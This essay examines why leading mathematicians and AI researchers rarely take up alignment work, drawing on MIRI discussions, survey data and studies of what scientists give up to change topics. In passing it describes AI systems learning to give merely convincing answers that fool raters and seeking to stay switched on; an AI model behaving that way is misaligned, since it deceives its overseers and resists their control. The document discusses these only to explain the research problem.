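# Why It Is Hard to Get Outside Researchers to Work on Alignment Problems That Do Not Interest Them

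## The claim that leading researchers cannot be paid to work on alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. For more than a decade, organisations that want it solved have tried to hand parts of it to mathematicians, computer scientists and other academics, often without success. People who work on alignment often explain this by saying that money does not persuade leading researchers, who work on what interests them and mostly aren't interested in alignment. The best-known version of this explanation is a remark from early 2022 about the mathematician Terence Tao.

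Alignment is a problem because developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They choose a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. Developers can learn from a high score how the system behaves in the cases they measured, but much less about how it will behave elsewhere. For instance, a system trained to give answers that people rate highly may learn to give true answers or merely convincing ones, and raters who cannot tell the two apart will score them the same. The difficulty grows as systems become better than their overseers at the task.

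### A small field in search of help

Much of the early work on alignment took place outside universities. One of the first organisations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told the grant-maker that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI planned to gather people who could map the theoretical obstacles, raise money to fund them, and hold research workshops. MIRI did not yet have a written list of problems to give these theorists, and Yudkowsky's own next task was to describe a batch of open problems as fast as he could.

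The pitch to mathematicians dates from the same years. A contributor to *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a July 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, remembers MIRI people saying between about 2012 and 2014 that alignment looked like a programming problem but was more of a mathematics problem. The contributor also recalls that MIRI made some attempt to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy.

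By 2021 the field was still tiny, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was close to despair. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from that September, a participant describes Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, as having perhaps four to six technical people besides its leaders. Yudkowsky said the main obstacle was technical. He expected that whoever first built an AI system of general human ability would have between three months and two years before a less careful competitor built another, and he said nobody knew how to align such a system in that time. He was not sure what to try himself. People who believed this had an obvious reason to want the most capable researchers available, already trained.

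Yudkowsky had no objection in principle to paying well. In his interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, with salaries matching those at the top hedge funds, where people could share research without publishing it to the world. He called this an impossible thought experiment.

### How academics choose their problems

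Researchers who don't work for the organisation that wants alignment solved usually have an agenda already. Choosing which questions to work on is one of the main freedoms of an academic job, though the job also constrains that choice.

A new professor at an American university typically has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The department decides largely on the strength of published papers and letters from senior people in the same specialism. Someone who spends three of those years on a question that no journal in the specialism covers, and that none of the letter-writers can assess, takes a serious career risk. Tenure removes the risk of dismissal, but other pressures remain. Peers review grant applications, and doctoral students need topics that will get them jobs. Mathematicians care about the esteem of the few dozen people who understand their work, all of whom are in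 the field they would be leaving. Researchers also want to follow their curiosity, which is why many of them accepted an academic salary.

A tenured mathematician would compare an offer from an alignment organisation with a job that already provides security, freedom and standing. The organisation may also be unable to offer the usual rewards of publishing. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and that each publication brings dangerous systems closer. He wanted companies to promote people for results they kept private. An academic working this way would have nothing to show colleagues for a year or more.

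### Ten million dollars for Tao

Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006. People working on alignment came to use his name as shorthand for perhaps the top hundred living mathematicians. A commenter on the published transcript of the 2021 chat asked whether anyone had considered actually paying him $10 million to work on the problem for a year, and admitted that people used to say this as a joke.

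Another commenter wondered whether anyone had tried simply asking Tao, since a very intelligent person might look at the arguments, conclude that the problem mattered more than anything else, and work on it without pay. Others worried about how people would approach him. They argued that his willingness to consider the question was limited, and that if dozens of forum users emailed him, he would reasonably infer that something odd was going on. They thought an established organisation should approach him through somebody he knew.

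A third suggestion was to drop the large fee and offer sabbaticals with no conditions attached to world-class mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists in general. The commenter thought ten million dollars would probably make little difference to Tao, but that many excellent people in theoretical subjects are short of research funding and would eagerly accept such an offer. Unlike the $10 million contract, this approach gives up control over what the guests do, in the hope that some will become interested in alignment.

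Participants disagreed most sharply about whether mathematical talent was what alignment research lacked. One argued that alignment needs people who can form reliable pictures of a domain nobody has yet explored, while mathematicians explore domains that someone has already defined. Another answered that the most famous mathematicians made their names by inventing new domains, and that the best might be a thousand times as productive as an ordinary researcher. The first participant also thought existing alignment researchers could tell from a trial period whether Tao had promise, much as English professors could tell whether he had any talent for writing. The second found it laughable that a field with no agreed methods should put Tao on probation.

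Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, developed the idea into a full scheme, drafted between November 2021 and November 2022. Invited researchers would each be offered about $5 million for a year's work, though Colbourn was willing to consider contracts as short as three months and sums as high as $1 billion. Invitations might go to any Fields medallist, or to anyone a panel of alignment researchers would pick for a dream team. Employers would also be paid; UCLA, for example, might receive $5 million alongside $10 million for Tao. Guests would first attend a two-week retreat with their families, spending one week on reading and one on discussion, and only those who engaged seriously would be offered the longer contract.

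No organisation took up Colbourn's plan, the most detailed version of the proposal, so no researcher received an offer or had the chance to refuse one. Colbourn approached people privately before publishing and found that staff at the large funders knew of the plan but were not keen enough to try even the retreat. Colbourn suspected a general aversion to downside risk. Publication was delayed by the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded much work of this kind, and by March 2023 Colbourn considered a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI more urgent.

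### Yudkowsky's answer

Bensinger opened a LessWrong thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), on 28 February 2022 for questions about a long series of debates that MIRI had hosted. The announcement on a sister forum, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), scheduled the session for 2 March and listed Yudkowsky among the five researchers taking part, so his remark about Tao dates from about the start of March 2022. A student beginning a doctorate had asked him how to be useful this late, and he had no advice. Somebody then asked, seriously, what he thought about hiring Terry Tao.

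In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Yudkowsky replies that MIRI would "absolutely pay [Tao] if he showed up" wanting to work on alignment. But he says that whenever he asked about trying something like this, all the advisers told him that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that do not interest them. He adds that MIRI had "already extensively verified" that paying does not particularly work for people such as university professors.

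The first part concerns a volunteer, so it does not show whether an offer would persuade someone reluctant. The part about Tao's level is the opinion of advisers whom Yudkowsky did not name. Only the last part reports a test, and that test was on other people. One reader immediately objected that Tao and John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician, are very different from even very good professors, and that von Neumann took contract work for extraordinary sums. Another reader could not tell whether MIRI had approached Tao and he had declined, or whether MIRI had inferred from his silence that he was not interested. That inference would be weak, since Tao might barely have heard of MIRI.

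Little is public about the verification. Yudkowsky did not say how many professors were involved, how much money was offered, or what MIRI had asked them to do. Other people familiar with the field gave partial accounts in LessWrong comments from around that time. One had heard that Open Philanthropy once tried to recruit this way and that the experiment failed because able academics produced useless research. Another said that some people had offered leading researchers more than $500,000 a year, on a small scale, and that academics in machine learning and computer science frequently refused. These accounts are recollections and hearsay, and they differ on whether the academics took the money. Yudkowsky's phrase about paying not working would fit either outcome.

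In June 2022, a LessWrong user signing as P. asked whether anyone had tried to get Tao to work on alignment, and knew of no attempt. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has said that he raised the subject with Tao in conversation. P. posted a draft email to Tao for criticism. Readers found it pushy because it told Tao what was important without giving him a reason to trust the sender's judgement, and because it showed no understanding of the curiosity that decides how he spends his time. P. then heard that someone better placed would soon contact Tao, and held off. A later reader asked for news and noted that no result had appeared.

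### Three claims in one

The debate over whether leading researchers can be paid to work on alignment mixes up three claims: that they will turn down the money, that they will take it but work on something else, and that they will try to solve the problem but be unable to help. These claims are easy to confuse because the problem stays unsolved in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy.

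Yudkowsky's advisers claimed that leading researchers would refuse such offers, but Colbourn doubted that anyone had tested this. Many people say that money does not motivate them, but few have had the chance to turn down a very large sum for legal and decent work. Even a mathematician with no taste for luxury could spend the money on scholarships or found an institute. Mathematicians have also left universities for hedge funds, so they are not generally indifferent to pay. The wording of the claim creates a harder problem, because it covers only problems "that don't interest them", and anyone who accepts an offer can later appear to have been interested all along. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026 and left academia for safety work at OpenAI, is a counterexample only if he was uninterested beforehand. A fair test needs some record of what people thought of alignment before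 they received an offer.

Even if leading researchers take the money, they may not work on the central problems. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, June 2022) argued that almost everyone already in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. On this view, another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. This is the ordinary academic incentive described earlier in this section, and it gets stronger when the funder cannot tell a central problem from a peripheral one. Colbourn conceded much of this. Famous recruits might produce clever work that missed the target but that everyone else felt obliged to take seriously, or they might drift into making AI systems more powerful. Colbourn proposed asking for a rough research plan before the fellowship began, and was willing to accept a good deal of "fake" research to get some of the real kind.

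The claim that leading researchers cannot help is the most pessimistic, because no contract can fix that. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that one cannot pay "$5 million apiece" to acknowledged geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work. He argued that such people became known in fields where feedback is quick and everyone can see which results are good, and that they may do less well without it. They probably do not know where the real difficulties lie, and neither they nor their funders can tell good alignment work from bad. He made a partial exception for very strong people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties, who he thought have better odds than a random person. This exception makes interest central again, as it was for the advisers.

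An example from the question session in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* helps explain the pessimism. Yudkowsky asked how one would state a theorem saying that an AI system will place two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate, inventing whatever technology this takes, without destroying the world. He said that anyone who could state it would have done more than all the work of alignment. If he is right, a mathematician who waits for a well-posed question will not get one until the work is done. The contributor to *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* has a similar worry, doubting in 2026 that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". The contributor describes the work as philosophical and conceptual before it is mathematical.

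Other researchers in the 2022 session saw far less need for genius. A reader asked what share of people could do useful alignment work, given good mentors, full-time funding and the motivation to do it. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, thought that most people who could get into a machine-learning PhD program at any university would be worth funding on those terms, along with about as many others. He said the shortage was of mentors. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, expected alignment to resemble other research fields in the long run, with room for many contributors. He attributed the current trouble to growing quickly without a good idea of what to do. On their view, supervision can largely supply the instincts an outsider lacks. But the question assumed people who already wanted to do the work, so neither answer helps with a professor who doesn't.

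## Why outside researchers decline: what surveys and interviews show

A professor may decline alignment work because they find it boring, think the danger is imaginary, expect advanced AI to be two hundred years away, or fear losing a grant. A recruiter would hear the same refusal in each case, but the professor would need something different before agreeing.

| Reason for declining | What might change the answer |
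| --- | --- |
| Does not believe that advanced AI is dangerous | Better arguments, or examples of the danger in existing systems |
| Believes it, but expects the danger far in the future | Faster progress in AI, or better evidence about dates |
| Has never studied the arguments | A few hours with someone who can explain them |
| Thinks nobody can make headway on the problem yet | A specific question, and a way to tell good answers from bad |
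| Fears for reputation or career | Journals, jobs and senior colleagues that reward the work |
| Has the wrong skills, or other commitments | A project close to current work, or support while retraining |
| Finds the work dull | Perhaps only a different problem |

Pay helps directly with the career risk, and it might also persuade a sceptic to consider alignment for a few months. A forum post, *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, proposed giving the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment. The post assumed that all but about twenty would accept and that they would probably make no progress. The aim was for them to discover how hard the problem is. One commenter doubted that this would work on sceptics who had already thought the matter through, since they would come away thinking that alignment researchers worry about edge cases. The same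 commenter expected about ten hours of honest conversation to have a decent chance of convincing a researcher who had not thought about it much.

### Researchers who had never considered the question

In January 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, discussed his attempts to interest AI researchers with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who thought safety very important but disagreed with much of MIRI's outlook. The notes of their conversation, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014), are a paraphrase. Muehlhauser said that the researchers he met had usually never studied the issue or thought about it much, and had not rejected the arguments for informed reasons.

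Muehlhauser's example was a researcher who says that AI is 300 years away. Muehlhauser would ask whether the researcher had read anything about forecasting AI, and the researcher would say no, it just seemed a long way off. He would then suggest looking at progress per hour of skilled research, since the number of hours was changing, and the researcher would admit to never having thought of that. These researchers were experts in some narrow part of AI. Nothing Muehlhauser wanted them to care about would affect their lives in the next five years, so they did not want to spend time catching up.

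Steinhardt thought that many of them were being reasonable. Even the best forecasters have a poor record on distant technology, so academics identify the next obstacle and work on it, and that obstacle is the same whether AI is 30 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser objected that someone who expects AI in more than 150 years should perhaps work on biosecurity instead. Steinhardt conceded that dates should influence which subfield a person enters, but not which problem they choose within it.

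By 2022 more researchers had at least heard of the subject. In February and March of that year Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and later drew lessons for recruiters in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Gates found 92 of them through their submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation did not mention AI safety, but Gates thought the very low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people. About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

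The basic argument was easy to convey, even to people unfamiliar with alignment. Gates told interviewees that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 interviewees called this argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had not heard of alignment before.

A few years later, many of the academics who answered another survey still knew little about the field's ideas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 replies, two-thirds of them from academics. Among the academics, 30% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. 70% knew equally little about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things,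 such as staying switched on.

Field found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, and recommended explaining the concepts first. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who are already worried also read more. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from Field's own fellowship programme, and their answers alone would produce some of the correlation. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a December 2022 re-analysis of a larger survey, found that researchers who had thought extensively about human-level AI were more sympathetic to alignment research, but the direction of cause is unclear there too.

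### Doubts about the danger and its date

That larger survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, polled authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still forthcoming when AI Impacts' *FAQ* appeared in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted.

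Few of these researchers ruled out disaster. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. But 55% of the 671 people who answered another question thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. These results are compatible, because an expert can think both that the danger is real and that the people who talk about it most are confused.

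Field's respondents had the same mixture of views. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, since the figures add up to 120 percent.

Some of the doubters Gates interviewed expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, or to catch problems in testing before release. Others said that designers would not choose such a dangerous objective, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen brought up misuse as the bigger problem. Arguments about a distant superintelligence are unlikely to persuade people who hold these views, some of whom asked for examples of the problem in current systems.

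Long timelines were another obstacle. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. In the 2022 interviews, 73 of the 97 researchers thought very general AI would arrive eventually. Of those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% expected it in 50 to 200 years. Gates concluded that expecting such AI to arrive is almost a prerequisite for being concerned about it. None of the interviewees who thought it would never arrive showed interest in alignment research, and those who expected it sooner showed more interest. The three interviewees who already worked on alignment all expected it within 50 years.

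Someone who told a recruiter in 2022 that the problem could wait may no longer think so, even if nobody has argued with them. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The published surveys are too old to show how many researchers have changed their minds since, so the 42% in Field's study is best read as describing views at the time.

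### A problem that is important, hard and not yet worth working on

The AI Impacts surveys also asked about alignment directly. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will carry out a request literally, even when the people making it meant something else. They then rated the problem's importance, its difficulty, and the value of working on it today compared with other problems in AI.

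*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016. Of those asked about the alignment problem, 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. A third thought it was harder than other problems.

By 2023 respondents took alignment more seriously. Grace and colleagues found that 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. The 2023 survey covered authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect of this change on opinion.

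Researchers can, without contradiction, rate a problem important, hard and no more valuable than others if they think it is too early to work on it. Steinhardt described this attitude to Muehlhauser in 2014. He said that academics often agree a problem matters but do not feel that the tools to solve it exist yet, so they wait, work on a related problem, or try to build the tools.

Steinhardt's example was program analysis, the study of how to prove things about software. People in that field were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. They would have been delighted to see progress on writing formal requirements that capture what people intuitively want, but few worked on it because everyone knew it was very hard and nobody saw a good approach. Steinhardt added that people tend to work on what they can evaluate, so a good measure of progress would attract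 them.

Steinhardt did not fully defend the academics, since he thought the field was probably ready to start on formal requirements despite the difficulty. He also saw obstacles besides the field's immaturity. Some researchers simply did not engage with Muehlhauser, and others could not see what MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, had to do with AI safety. Steinhardt agreed with the second group. He cared about the problem and had the relevant skills, but because he did not want to work on MIRI's version of it, a recruiter might well have recorded him as uninterested.

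The survey question did not ask for reasons, so the answers don't show why someone rated alignment work as no more valuable than other work. They might think that it is premature, that better-qualified people are doing it, or that other AI problems are just as pressing. The interviews support the first explanation to some extent, since nearly all the interviewees who expressed interest in alignment research said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive.

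### Recommending safety research and doing it

The most quoted result from these surveys is that most AI researchers want more safety research. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered the question thought that society should prioritise it more, up from 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another survey of machine-learning researchers, reports a figure of 68% and cautions that different definitions may explain part of the increase since 2016.

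A recruiter can learn very little from that 70%. The question was about what society should prioritise, and its definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research. Some respondents saw a version that also included reducing bias in AI models. A researcher could say yes while thinking of their own current work, or of a problem very different from alignment.

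Researchers can consistently want more alignment research and leave it to others, as most people do with firefighting. AI Impacts sent its survey to more than 20,000 people. If one in a hundred of them moved into alignment, the field would gain over 200 researchers, far more than the handful at Redwood Research in 2021, and the other 99% could carry on as before.

Neither AI Impacts nor Field reported asking respondents whether they would work on alignment themselves. Gates did ask, and so came closest to measuring both support for alignment research and willingness to do it in the same people, although Gates measured agreement with the arguments rather than support for more research. The wording varied between interviews, and Gates tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Of the 55 who gave some answer, three already worked on alignment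 and 13 were potentially interested. The proportion was probably lower among all 97 interviewees, because Gates tended to ask those who were more likely to be interested.

Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether researchers were willing to work on alignment. Gates had 50 people's views on both questions. Of those who accepted the argument, 68% said no to working on alignment, compared with 69% of those who did not accept it. The sample is small, and the sceptics were probably unusually friendly, since Gates had judged it worthwhile to ask them. Still, the result gives little support to the theory that researchers will work on alignment once they are convinced.

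Those who said no mostly said that it was not their problem to address, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some did not feel that they were at the forefront of such research and thought they would be a bad fit. Gates suspected that many of them had heard a narrower question, which was whether they had enough freedom to add a project on alignment, as they understood it, that was related to their current research. People who answer that question are thinking about their existing job, and may say no without considering what they would do with a free year and a salary.

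Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. About half, 42, said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 12 said it had led them to do anything new at work, and none of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Eleven of the 13 people who had expressed interest answered the follow-up, which is too few to conclude that stated interest is worthless. But it did not predict much, and a survey of researchers' intentions alone would have the same weakness.

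Hobbhahn (2022), a doctoral student in Germany, had a similar experience. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students. Most people were more open than Hobbhahn expected. They acknowledged the problem and often asked how they could contribute. But even those who agreed it was very serious rarely changed what they did, and many preferred to describe their existing topic in safety terms.

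Hobbhahn attributed much of this to career risk. The students knew that they had to publish, that alignment was not an established academic field, and that colleagues might not take them seriously. They often cared most about being shown how to combine safety research with an academic career. This reason is more specific than the ones Gates's interviewees gave, and perhaps more candid, since Hobbhahn was a student in the same position. However, this account rests on one person's impressions without a systematic count.

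Whether senior researchers are more reluctant is unclear. From a handful of conversations, Hobbhahn got the impression that postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, and suggested that this was because their standing depends on their present field and they have watched many waves of AI enthusiasm collapse. The 2022 re-analysis of the AI Impacts data also found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. But in Gates's interviews, age made little difference, and researchers at higher-ranked universities or with more highly cited work were more likely to accept the arguments. Gates did not correct these results for the large number of comparisons, so they may be due to chance, though they still count against the idea that the best researchers are especially hard to convince.

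### Lack of interest in the strict sense

A researcher lacks interest in the strict sense if they accept that the problem is real, urgent and ready for work, have the skills, would suffer no professional harm, and still prefer to do something else. Nobody has measured how common this is, but there is some evidence on what researchers find interesting. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 randomly selected machine-learning authors to rate introductory readings on AI safety.

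Respondents scored each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. A series of blog posts by Steinhardt scored highest, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, all three aimed at machine-learning researchers. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already concerned about AI risk tend to admire, scored lowest. Respondents complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence and for authors who did AI research.

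The researchers' preferences may reflect more than how the articles were written. Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series mostly argues that larger AI systems behave in qualitatively new ways, and discusses the risks only in part of the last of its four posts, so researchers may have liked it because it left out the claims they dislike. Another reader suspected that respondents were reacting to the authors' standing, and proposed swapping the names to find out. The study also measured approval, and a person can enjoy an article about AI safety without becoming more willing to work on it.

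The technical side of alignment seems to hold researchers' attention. Hobbhahn found people curious when the conversation began with systems that nobody can interpret or control, and much less receptive when it began with human extinction. Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting change in beliefs after a single conversation, and those who had rejected the alignment argument were, if anything, slightly more likely to report one. People who found the subject dull probably would not have kept thinking about it for months.

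Lack of interest in the strict sense probably accounts for a minority of refusals among machine-learning researchers. More of them doubt that the danger is real or near, do not know of a specific problem they could work on, or do not want to disrupt their existing research. Lack of interest could be more common than it looks, because "I don't have the right skills" is a politer answer than "I find this tedious", especially to an interviewer who plainly cares about alignment. Reluctance to disrupt existing research is also partly a matter of interest, since researchers may find alignment fascinating and still like their own problem better.

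Very little of this evidence concerns the people Yudkowsky's advisers had in mind. Gates's interviewees included 38 doctoral students and three full professors. Of those who gave a view on the alignment argument, 16 worked on mathematics or theory within AI. Just over half of those 16 did not accept the argument, though Gates warned against trusting any comparison between subfields. Neither the interviews nor the surveys sampled pure mathematicians, who may be harder to recruit. Hobbhahn could suggest that someone who worked on neural networks try interpreting them, which would let them keep most of their tools, but a number theorist would usually have to move much further from their existing work.

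## What it costs to change the subject a scientist works on

The further a researcher has to move, the more an organisation has to offer. Economists describe what an offer has to cover with a participation condition, an inequality that holds when a person is willing to accept:

pay + interest + career value − switching cost ≥ outside option

Each term is an amount of money per year:

- Pay is the salary on offer.
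- Interest is the salary a researcher would give up to work on this problem instead of one they feel neutral about. It is negative for a problem they dislike.
- Career value is what the work adds to their later salary and standing.
- Switching cost is what they lose in skill, reputation and time by changing subject.
- The outside option is the value of the best thing they could do instead. For a tenured professor this is usually the present job, with its own pay, interest and career value.

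Solving for pay gives the lowest salary the researcher will accept, which is the outside option plus the switching cost, minus interest in the work and career value.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a professor earns $200,000 a year, enjoys their research enough to give up $150,000 a year for it, and gains $50,000 a year in career value. Their current job is therefore worth $400,000 a year to them. An alignment organisation offers them a one-year contract. Changing subject would cost the professor $100,000, and the year would add only $20,000 in career value because little of the work is publishable. The organisation would therefore need to pay $480,000, minus the dollar value of any interest the professor has in the new problem.

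| Interest in the alignment problem | Required pay | Required pay if each dollar above $300,000 is worth only 50 cents to the professor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150,000 (as much as in their own field) | $330,000 | $360,000 |
| $50,000 | $430,000 | $560,000 |
| $0 | $480,000 | $660,000 |
| −$100,000 (they dislike it) | $580,000 | $860,000 |

Even a professor who likes alignment as much as their own field needs a raise of $130,000. After that, each dollar's worth of interest lost adds a dollar to the required pay in the middle column and up to two dollars in the last one. The last column is probably closer to what people mean when they say mathematicians don't care about money. A comfortable professor gets less out of an extra dollar, so the required pay rises faster, but some amount would still be enough. The claim of Yudkowsky's advisers would be literally true only if extra money became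 worthless to the researcher at some point, or if the required pay exceeded any budget.

The length of the contract also matters, because the researcher pays most of the switching cost only once. Spread over five years instead of one, the same $100,000 comes to $20,000 a year, and the required pay of an uninterested professor in the middle column falls from $480,000 to $400,000. Colbourn's proposed contracts of three months to a year would be expensive by this measure. But five years away may make it hard to return to the old field, which would raise the switching cost.

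Meeting the condition gets a researcher to sign. Economists study what the researcher does afterwards separately, as the multitask problem. An organisation also cannot see most of these terms. A few researchers name a figure, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did for a year of alignment work, but economists usually have to infer the terms from the offers people receive and the choices they make.

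### What biologists give up in order to publish

Some of the best evidence that scientists accept lower pay for scientific freedom comes from biologists looking for jobs. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed PhD biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts, and asked for the details of each job offer they had received. The main sample contains 66 biologists with 166 research offers, and the average salary offered was a little over $60,000. Firms that allowed their scientists to publish offered about 25% less than firms that did not.

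The discount appears only when Stern compares offers made to the same person. Across the whole sample, offers with permission to publish paid about 3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is because the most able biologists get higher salary offers and also tend to get offers from firms that encourage publishing, so a simple average mixes the effect of ability on pay with the effect of permission to publish.

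A hypothetical example shows how this hides the discount. A strong biologist has two offers of $90,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from a firm that forbids it. A weaker biologist has one offer of $45,000 from a firm that allows publishing and two of $60,000 from firms that forbid it. Each would earn 25% less by taking a job that allows publishing. But across all six offers, the jobs that allow publishing average $75,000 and the others average $80,000, a difference of only about 6%.

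Stern's estimate is famous, but it probably depends on a dozen or so jobs that forbade publication, since more than 90% of the offers allowed it and the salary analysis used only 123 offers. The discount also shrinks, and becomes only marginally significant, when Stern leaves out university posts. Other measures in the survey are consistent with the estimate. Outside universities, the firms with the strongest incentives to publish paid about 20% less than those with the weakest. Of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 gave the best-paid job the top rank for freedom to choose projects.

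For alignment, the most relevant question in the survey was whether a job would let the biologist continue their existing research. Just under half of the offers allowed this, and those offers paid less. But some of the difference reflects the type of employer, and it is no longer statistically significant once Stern accounts for this. The evidence that scientists accept lower salaries to publish is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so to keep their topic.

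An average discount is also a poor guide to what any particular recruit would accept. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to consider it a burden. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that an employer who needs secrecy can find people who will accept it for little extra pay.

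More capable scientists wanted more money to stop publishing, because they valued publishing more. Sauermann and Roach conclude that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. This is a problem for the kind of closed project Yudkowsky imagined, since the people who would join for the least money are, on average, not the ones he most wanted.

### The price of a small change of direction

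Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured the cost of changing topic more directly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own projects for many of its grants. It also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a subject such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Scientists who don't like the subject can ignore the call and apply for an ordinary grant, so Myers could infer from their choices how they weigh money against changing topic.

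Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this trade-off. An algorithm compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers and gave a high similarity score when both dealt with the same rare topics. Using about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, Myers estimated how the chance of applying rose with the similarity score and with the money available. Myers also adjusted for the number of rivals a scientist would expect, since a larger fund attracts more of them. Dividing the effect of similarity by the effect of money gives the extra money needed to keep a scientist as likely to apply when a call is less similar to their past work.

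The 2018 draft of Myers's paper estimated that shifting a scientist's subject by one standard deviation would cost a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The fourfold figure also appears in the online appendix to the final version, but the final abstract gives no dollar amount and says only that even a small change requires substantial funding. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in their work, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

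One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The projects within one standard deviation of a typical next step include three that a virologist could move between without leaving the field: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

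Money had some influence on who applied, but similarity to the call had far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) includes a chart from the paper in which being in the top 1% for similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Most people who answered a targeted call were therefore already close to its subject.

This explains how the NIH can run targeted calls without quadrupling the size of its grants. A modest premium is enough for scientists who hardly have to change subject. Awards under these calls were about 8% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, as Stern had done with job offers, the difference rose to 12% over the life of the grant and 22% in its first year.

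Targeted calls may still be good value. The 2018 draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal, but the 2020 paper concludes that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the additional cost. An alignment funder should be careful with this result, because the NIH benefits from productive scientists who already work near the subject of the call, and hardly anyone worked near alignment in its early years.

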